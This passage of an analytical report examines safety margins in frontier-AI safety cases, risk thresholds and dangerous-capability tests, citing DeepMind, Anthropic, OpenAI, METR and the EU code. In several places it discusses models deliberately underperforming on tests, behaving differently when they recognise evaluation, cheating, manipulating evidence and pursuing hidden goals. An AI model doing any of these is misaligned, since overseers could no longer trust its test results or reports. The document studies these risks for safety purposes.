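Now suppose the developer adds a second argument that would be enough on its own and also has a doubt of 5%. The conclusion fails only if both arguments are wrong.

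| Second argument | Chance that both are wrong | Risk left, however low the stated estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5% | 5 in 10,000 |
| Wrong whenever the first is | 5% | 5 in 10,000 |
| Wrong 30% of the time when the first is | 1.5% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Fully independent | 0.25% | 2.5 in 100,000 |

At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, only the fully independent argument is good enough, and it requires a margin of about 1.3. In the other three cases, no stated estimate is low enough.

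The table assumes that the risk if wrong stays at 1% when both arguments fail. This may be too optimistic, since a model for which both arguments fail may be more capable than one for which only one fails. If the risk rises to 5% in that case, even the fully independent argument leaves a risk of 1.25 in 10,000.

Two arguments are independent if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. Arguments with different authors or evidence may still not be independent, because they may depend on the same premise. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example, programmers write a program from a specification and testers use the same specification to judge its outputs. If the specification is wrong, the program and the tests can share the mistake. With the example's made-up probabilities, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring a specification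 that testers can check more easily reduces this to 13%.

Google DeepMind published an AI safety case with two such lines of argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both exceptional stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). It then argued from tests that Gemini lacked one or the other. In an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance on the tests, which would undermine both lines of argument at once.

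Even a small shared doubt can cancel most of the benefit of a second argument. Suppose each argument independently has a 5% chance of failing, and there is also a 2% chance that the model hid its abilities, which would make both fail. The chance that both fail is then about 2.2%, compared with 0.25% without the shared doubt.

Some objections weaken only one line of argument. The reviewers pointed out that people have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers. These incidents weaken the argument that a model without exceptional stealth is harmless, but the argument from situational awareness could still hold.

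The cyber case could combine tests of the model's skill with evidence that the company can withdraw it in time. These rely on different evidence, so the doubts about them should overlap less. But an unexpectedly skilled model might be better at both attacking and avoiding detection. Barrett and colleagues also note that the stages of detection and withdrawal may share a budget and staff.

Developers have no statistics for estimating the overlap, but they can go through the doubts about the first argument and ask which would also defeat the second. Suppose that shared problems account for 1.3 percentage points of the first argument's 5% doubt, and that the second argument fails 5% of the time in the other cases where the first fails. The second argument then fails about 30% of the time when the first does, as in the table. Although shared problems account for only about a quarter of the doubt,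 the risk that both arguments fail is about six times what it would be if they were independent. Dung and Mai suggest that decisions about which AI systems to develop or release should consider this kind of analysis.

### What a case should report

A safety case should first define the harm, the system and the period it covers. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They were also unsure whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools and memory. They argued that the case needed an explanation of what would make it invalid, because developers are trying to improve many of the abilities it assumes the model lacks.

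The case should then list the remaining doubts and give a probability for each, or at least identify the weakest parts. DeepMind listed several defeaters, but it did not estimate the risks they posed or explain why those risks were acceptable.

Each doubt also needs its own risk if wrong. If withdrawing a model takes eight days instead of seven, the danger may hardly change, but if monitoring misses an attack altogether, it could rise a great deal. An analyst can multiply each doubt by the probability of catastrophe if that part is wrong, then add the results:

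overall probability ≤ *y* + *x*₁*h*₁ + *x*₂*h*₂ + …

This upper limit holds even if the doubts are related, as long as each *h* allows for other parts being wrong too. Suppose each of the seven parts in the cyber example has a doubt of 0.7%. If *h* is 1% for every part, the doubts contribute a risk of 49 in 100,000. If *h* is 1% for detection and 1 in 10,000 for the other six, they contribute 7.4 in 100,000. Both cases have the same 95% confidence, but the second has less than a sixth of the risk from doubt.

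For new kinds of attack, *h* may be impossible to estimate accurately. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers rely on monitoring because they can't foresee these attacks, which also prevents them from judging how much harm a monitoring failure would cause. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can withstand an attack that nobody predicted. This would lower *h* even if nobody could estimate it precisely.

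Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases start too late to make much use of such measures, because those cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation, a safety case covers the decisions engineers made throughout design as well as the tests. AI developers could likewise record how they removed or reduced each hazard during training, what risk remained and who accepted it.

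Finally, the developer should state the lowest probability the case can support, *xh*, which was 5 in 10,000 in the example with one argument. The developer could still report an estimate of 1 in a billion, but readers would see that the case as a whole can't justify a figure that low.

The person who approves the release also has to understand where these numbers come from. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a convincing safety case that nobody involved really understands. They propose that decision-makers write a short statement of their own understanding, including what they don't grasp and whether those gaps matter. Assessors could check this understanding by asking the decision-makers to explain the argument, predict what would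 happen if a part failed, and say what would change their minds. The team designed such tests for an imaginary robotics company but has not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

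## Margins in AI risk thresholds

Once developers know the lowest probability their safety case can support, they need a limit to compare it with. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have used such limits for decades, though no test can show that a particular design meets them. AI developers have mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm, which makes a margin hard to measure.

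### Limits that nobody can test

American and European guidance for airliners limits each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, to an average probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore allowed one in 10 million for all system failures together, assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

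Manufacturers calculate the probability for each condition from component failure rates, which they can measure. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For software, they prescribe how strictly the manufacturer must specify, review and test it, and don't ask for a failure probability.

The usual American limit on core damage in nuclear reactors is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists limits ten times stricter for France, Russia, Finland and Canada. Up to 2012, the worldwide rate was about one core-melt accident per 5,000 reactor-years, twice the American limit. No single plant runs long enough to test whether it meets the limit, so operators calculate the risk with fault trees and event trees. The NRC treats the result as one consideration among several.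 A plant must also keep multiple barriers and physical safety margins, even if its calculated risk would be acceptable without them.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive tolerates a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The British nuclear regulator uses the same two figures for the public, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Between these limits, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

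Under this rule, a company can't skip a cheap precaution just because its risk estimate meets the limit, so people keep some protection if the estimate is wrong. That protection is weakest for estimates below 1 in a million, which are also the hardest to check. Zamalloa-Chion notes that American dam guidelines avoid this problem by applying the principle at every level of risk.

All three regimes handle uncertainty mainly through requirements that don't depend on the estimate. None of them requires a larger ratio of limit to estimate when the limit is stricter.

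### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave an early account of how AI developers could set risk thresholds. One such threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards at a set level of ability, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that developers use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

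Developers' capability thresholds often leave out much of what determines the risk, such as how many people want to misuse a model. Suppose a model gives an amateur group a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a biological attack. The yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 if one group tries each year and about 1 in 100 if ten do, although the model is no more capable. Developers can't tell from a margin measured in capability whether it covers that tenfold difference.

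### Marginal risk

Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. This makes sense when an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, because withholding the model would then prevent little harm. European transport regulators have a similar principle, that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But AI developers have no common baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, earlier states of the world, the developer's previous model and competitors' models as baselines.

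A moving baseline can let the total risk climb unnoticed. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the most dangerous one on the market, the permitted risk can reach almost 11 times the original after 25 releases without anyone breaking the rule.

The NRC prevents this by limiting both the risk added by each change and the plant's total risk. If a proposed change would raise a reactor's yearly chance of core damage by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator generally has to show that the total yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000.

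Marginal risk can also need a larger margin than absolute risk, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk at 10 in 100,000 with its old model and 11 in 100,000 with its new one, so it reports an added risk of 1 in 100,000. If both estimates are half the true values, the added risk is 2 in 100,000, and a twofold margin covers the error. If only the new model's estimate is half the true value, the added risk is 12 in 100,000, twelve times what the developer reported. Marginal estimates are therefore most reliable when the same errors affect both models.

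### Numbers proposed for AI

Published numerical limits on AI risk are scarce, and most are illustrations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes one in its template *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). That limit, quoted from Siméon Campos and colleagues, allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not.

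The chance that the argument behind a risk estimate is wrong matters little when the limit is as loose as 10%. If that chance is 1%, and disaster is certain if the argument is wrong, the estimate needs a safety margin of only a factor of 1.1, so an estimate of about 9% would meet the limit. But no estimate is low enough to meet a limit of 1% or less.

There is little agreement on how to set AI risk thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis each averaged about 0.6, while basing them on the risks people accept in everyday life averaged zero. The experts agreed more strongly, at 0.82, that other industries' thresholds may not suit AI.

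Two of the proposals tie the margin to how bad the harm is. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger "margin of safety" for irreversible harm. Caputo and colleagues, whose paper came out of an expert meeting at Oxford, want buffers that are sized to the measurement error in each field and grow as a system moves into more dangerous tiers.

The required-margin formula supports part of this. Suppose a government accepts one expected death a year from a type of accident. The limit on the annual probability is then 1 in 1,000 for an accident that kills 1,000 people and 1 in a million for one that kills a million. If doubt about the argument adds 5 in 10 million to the probability in both cases, the first limit needs almost no margin, and the second needs a margin of a factor of 2. For an accident that kills 10 million, no margin would be enough, because the doubt alone exceeds the limit of 1 in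 10 million.

The margin grows here because the limit has become stricter. Adding another factor for severity would count severity twice, unless estimates are also less reliable for worse harms. They often are, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check them against.

### Working through a limit of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a regulator allows one AI developer a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The table shows how much doubt there can be about the developer's safety argument before the risk exceeds that limit.

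| Yearly risk if the argument is wrong | Doubt for which a margin of 2 is enough | Doubt at which no estimate is low enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| Certain catastrophe | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |

Judging by the error rates that Ord and colleagues collected, the chance that a single unreplicated argument is wrong is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If that chance is 1 in 100, a margin of 2 is enough only when the risk under a wrong argument would be at most 1 in 200 a year. If it is 5%, the level that Barrett and colleagues aimed for in part of their cyber case, that risk would have to be at most about 1 in 1,000 a year.

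A developer might argue that its model can't help anyone make a pandemic weapon. Even if that is wrong, the chance that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe must be less than 1 in 200 each year. That might be true if few people try, most of them fail for other reasons, and the developer notices the rest in time to stop them. The developer would need evidence for each of these claims that doesn't rely on the tests that wrongly suggested the model couldn't help.

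If the developer also allows for unmodelled risk using NASA's fivefold ratio, the margin rises from 2 to 10, and the developer must report a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000.

The limit might also have to cover several companies. Caputo and colleagues note that society bears the combined risk from all developers, and the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's code expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 providers. If ten developers share the limit equally, as an aircraft's 100 failure conditions do, each gets 1 in 100,000. A developer with a 1 in 100 chance that its safety argument is wrong could then accept a risk of only 1 in 2,000 in that case.

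### The margin in the EU's code

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's code, providers sort each serious risk into tiers, which they must define by what a model can do. They may also include estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current level. Providers then apply the tiers with a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", and may go ahead only if they judge each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.

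The margin has to cover different kinds of uncertainty, which need different calculations. To account for errors in the assessment, a provider can measure what the code calls the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For example, OpenAI's record of forecasting misbehaviour before release could justify a margin of 1.5 for a typical error or 21 for a bad one. But those forecasts concerned fairly minor misbehaviour, and no provider has a comparable record for catastrophes.

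The chance that people get around a safeguard is better treated as a fixed addition to the risk. Suppose a model would carry a 1 in 100 yearly risk of catastrophe without its filters, and a 1 in a million risk with them. If there is a 1% chance that someone finds a reliable way past the filters, that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. Making the filters better at stopping ordinary attacks won't reduce that figure.

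The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so two providers with the same evidence could use margins of 1.5 and 21 and each call its own appropriate. A provider that estimates risk in words might add a margin by treating "moderate" as "high", much as Bloomfield and colleagues suggested discounting a claim by one integrity level. But an integrity level spans a factor of ten, while the step from "moderate" to "high" has no defined width.

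Some of the code's other duties help when an estimate is wrong. Providers must state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification and review their framework at least once a year, or sooner after serious incidents and near misses that suggest a risk has become unacceptable. The chairs also asked the EU's AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply, and that guidance would be an obvious place to address the size of the margin. The code is voluntary, but under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine providers of these models from August 2026. Officials may then have to decide whether a particular margin was appropriate.

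### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards. The policy left the size of this capability margin to judgement. Early versions also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

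Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument about whether to pause, but it doesn't help determine how far below a limit a risk estimate should be.

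The new policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If the chance of such harm is already 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year if a 10% increase counts as significant, but 1 in 1,000 if only a doubling does. The limit can therefore vary tenfold depending on how "significantly" is interpreted, even before anyone adds a safety margin.

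Anthropic asks for better evidence as models become more powerful. While sabotage by an AI system is "merely plausible", a fairly simple case based on the model's limitations may be enough. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards", because a model might have manipulated the evidence. This is a reasonable response to growing doubt, and it depends on the model's abilities, not on how small the estimated probability is. The policy also treats the automation threshold as met if the company expects the speed of AI progress to double, even before observing it, which gives some early warning.

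In its *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), OpenAI promises measurable capability thresholds and says it won't deploy models that exceed them until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the trade article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

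A clause of this kind can create a margin without reducing risk. Suppose a developer estimates its risk at 1 in 100,000, exactly at its limit, then raises the limit to 1 in 10,000 in response to a careless competitor's release. The margin grows from 1 to 10, although the developer's model is no safer and the world has become more dangerous.

Other companies are no more precise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company may be more careful in practice. Most of the criteria come from a proposal by the same research group,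 SaferAI, which favours numerical limits.

METR's template, which companies can copy to comply with the EU's code, includes a promise of "appropriate safety margins". It has blanks for the probability that a model will reach the next tier within some number of months, but none for the size of the margin.

Companies may have a legal reason to stay vague about their safety margins. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. A violation would be harder to prove if a developer had promised an "appropriate" margin than if it had promised a tenfold one.

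### Numbers or words

The best argument for numbers is that outsiders can check them. If a company raises its limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, anyone can see the change, whereas a company that redefines "acceptable" may not need to edit its framework. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without an explicit limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but nobody else can examine that level. With numbers, a regulator can also add up the risk from several developers and see how much a safeguard reduces it.

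Those who prefer thresholds in words rather than numbers doubt that anyone can estimate the risk well enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, attributes the difficulty of setting thresholds partly to a "nascent understanding of AI risk". In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, concern about the lack of reliable estimation methods scored 1.23, and concern that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold scored 1.44. Zamalloa-Chion, who collected the limits from other industries, doesn't want regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

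These objections apply mainly to the estimate. A limit is a decision about how much risk to accept, so a government can state it as a number even when nobody can measure the risk accurately. If a developer's estimate ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, its evidence is not good enough to show that it meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it could still claim to meet a limit of "low".

A decision also needn't follow automatically from a risk estimate. The surveyed experts were evenly split on a strict rule for systems that exceed a risk threshold, with an average score of zero. They agreed much more strongly, at 1.49, that exceeding a threshold should lead to closer scrutiny before release. Caputo and colleagues would use numbers where they are meaningful and scenarios where the error bars are too wide. They would also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a smaller margin. A developer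 that wanted to cut its margin from 10 to 2 would then have to show that its estimates had become more accurate, not just report a lower risk.

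## Margins in tests of dangerous capabilities

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks that resemble part of a dangerous activity, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how many it completes. The result shows what the model can do but doesn't measure how likely it is to cause harm.

Developers therefore usually set the margin in something they can measure. They can keep the test result well below the level that triggers safeguards, and they can limit how much more computing power goes into training, or how many months pass, before the next test. They would need to know how the chance of harm rises with capability to convert any of these margins into a ratio of probabilities, and nobody has measured that for catastrophes.

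Test scores also lack a natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so a small rise in score could be a large gain in ability. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. This unit is easier to interpret than a percentage score, but going from one hour to two may not be the same improvement as going from ten to twenty.

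### From a score to a probability of harm

METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model nearly always completes very short tasks and nearly always fails very long ones, and its success rate falls fastest in between.

A similar curve could link a model's time horizon to the chance that an attack succeeds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack on a power grid takes 640 hours of expert work, and an amateur helped by a model with a 640-hour horizon succeeds half the time. Suppose also that each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by four. The table shows what happens if testers measure only half of the model's true horizon.

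| Measured horizon | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance if the true horizon is double | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 hours | 1 in 4,097 | 1 in 1,025 | 4.0 |
| 40 hours | 1 in 257 | 1 in 65 | 4.0 |
| 160 hours | 1 in 17 | 1 in 5 | 3.4 |
| 640 hours | 1 in 2 | 4 in 5 | 1.6 |
| 2,560 hours | 94% | 98% | 1.05 |

The same mistake in the test quadruples a small probability but hardly changes a large one. Suppose amateurs make 20 attempts a year and 1 successful attack in 10 becomes a catastrophe. A measured horizon of 10 hours then implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 with a margin of 2. If the true horizon is 20 hours, the risk is about 1 in 500, twice the limit.

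The ratio levels off at 4 at the low end of this curve, so a margin of 4 would cover a twofold error in the horizon whether the chance of success was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The margin would not have to grow as the estimate shrank.

That conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. An S-shaped curve based on the bell curve, with the same midpoint and slope at that point, gives a 19% chance of success at 320 hours, while the logistic curve gives 20%. Tests in that range would hardly distinguish the two. But with the bell-curve version, doubling a 40-hour horizon raises the chance of success 18-fold, and doubling a 10-hour horizon raises it 75-fold. The required margin would then grow as the estimate shrank, as it did for the bridge loads.

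### Why scores come out too low

Testers may fail to bring out a model's best performance because they write poor instructions, provide the wrong tools or test a version that refuses dangerous requests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared the methods that eight developers reported using to avoid this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several, including better instructions, tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested versions trained without the usual refusals. The institute found no methods mentioned by at least four of the other five developers.

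This comparison covers which methods developers used but not how much each one raised the scores, which is what developers need to know to set a margin. A developer could collect that data by having specialists spend a month improving the test setup. If they raised a model's horizon from four hours to eight, later tests with the ordinary setup would need a margin of at least a factor of two in task length. The margin might have to be larger, because the specialists could also have missed improvements.

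Scores also depend on how much computing power testers use to run the model. The institute's comparison lists up to 12 attempts per challenge in OpenAI's cyber tests and 10 to 50 in Google DeepMind's. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. It then has an 11% chance of solving it within 12 attempts, 39% within 50 and 99% within 500. An attacker who can make 500 attempts and recognize a success is therefore much more likely to succeed than a 12-attempt test would suggest. But more attempts won't help if the model lacks a necessary skill.

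After a test, people may give the model better tools or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, in which models have no external tools. It suggested this was because recent training had not focused on working without tools, but warned that it had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure. If this explanation is right, a test without tools would have missed much of the recent improvement.

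A model that recognizes a test might behave differently than it would in real use, or even underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but it also revealed many cases of cheating. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

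A larger capability margin is a poor safeguard against deliberate underperformance, because there is no obvious limit to how much ability a model might hide. It is better to treat the possibility of underperformance as doubt about the whole argument, which adds the same amount to the overall probability of catastrophe however low the model scored.

Tests can also be too easy. When a model completes nearly every task, testers can't tell what harder tasks it could complete. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported that its tests put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the invented logistic curve, an attack is about 30 times as likely to succeed with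 a 66-hour horizon as with a 12-hour one.

Harder tests take many hours to prepare because people have to do the tasks too. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work before anyone tested a model.

Estimates of how long the tasks take people are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for it. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size changes a small probability on the logistic curve about fivefold.

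### A margin measured in months

Even a perfect test goes out of date as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

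At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. The last column of the table uses the low end of the invented logistic curve, where the probability rises with the square of the horizon.

| Months between tests | Rise in time horizon | Rise in a small probability of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 12 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

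Suppose a developer needs stronger safeguards for any model with a 40-hour horizon and tests every six months. For its models to stay below that threshold until the next test, the best one must now have a horizon of no more than about 13 hours. If the safeguards would take another three months to build, the margin has to cover nine months of progress, and the highest acceptable result drops to about 7 hours. If the true horizon could also be 2.3 times the measured one, the highest acceptable result drops to 3 hours.

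The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, which puts the six-month rise between about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. But the reanalysis could not rule out bias from more skilled people attempting the harder tasks.

The trend can also change. Cotra noted that from 2019 to 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. A developer that still assumed a doubling every seven months would expect a 1.8-fold rise between tests six months apart, much less than the recent 3.2-fold rise.

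Capabilities also rise in jumps as new models are released. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, 2.5 times as long. On the current trend, it would have risen 1.6-fold. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide interval, so the difference could be due to chance, but a developer should still base its margin on the largest jump it considers plausible, not on the average.

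Developers also can't assume that other dangerous abilities grow at the same rate as software skills, so a margin for biological weapons capabilities needs to be based on the trend in those capabilities.

### Buffers that developers have set

Early safety policies tied the timing of tests to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, called for tests after any increase of more than twofold. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also from 2023, set the interval at fourfold, and Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, aimed for sixfold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning, and Anthropic later extended this to six months. The companies have since dropped these rules.

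Companies can set the interval between tests in computing power or in months, and each rule can miss different kinds of progress. If a company trains larger models faster, a compute rule makes it test sooner, while a calendar rule lets more progress go untested. If horizons began to double every 1.8 months, for example, they would rise tenfold during a six-month gap between tests. But a compute rule can miss improvements from better tools, which need no extra training. Using both rules, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind once did, covers more of these cases.

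Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports. The second came out in August 2026 and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At METR's current doubling time, time horizons can triple in six months.

METR's example safety framework defines tiers by task length. A model reaches the tier for AI research if it has a 50% chance of completing realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. Under the framework, developers run lighter tests at some points in training and full tests at others, and they use larger safety margins when uncertainty is greater.

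Developers can also apply safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. According to METR's example, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did this for biological weapons risks because they thought the models might have reached the dangerous level. The size of this margin is unclear, but it doesn't depend on converting a test score into a probability.

### METR's check of Anthropic's August risk report

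Outsiders seldom get to compare a published risk assessment with the private evidence behind it. METR did so for the part of Anthropic's August report that covers AI systems speeding up AI research. Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase must plausibly be due to AI.

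Anthropic's public report acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

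METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, contrary to Anthropic's claim that they were below it.

An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below a threshold of 2, and the uncertainty was far larger than that. For October, most of the METR team put progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If an estimate can be too low by a factor of 1.5, it must be below about 1.3 for a company to be confident that the true figure is under 2.

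METR's own estimate is hard to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, though no longer on Anthropic's alone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

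Anthropic did not immediately respond when Chan and Huamani asked for comment. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

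METR had raised a related problem earlier in the year in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which dealt with the February risk report. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Testing more thoroughly for full automation would not have fixed this gap. METR also criticized the use of a survey, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

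### When a "very low" finding calls for harder tests

A finding of "very low" risk can go out of date within months. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The finding also covered future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap that had existed in one of its filters for eleven months.

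Test errors distort small probabilities most, which is a reason to require harder tests after every finding of "very low". But testers have little reason to build harder tests for a model that fails every easy task, and under this rule they could never stop, because a good result on the harder tests would require still harder ones.

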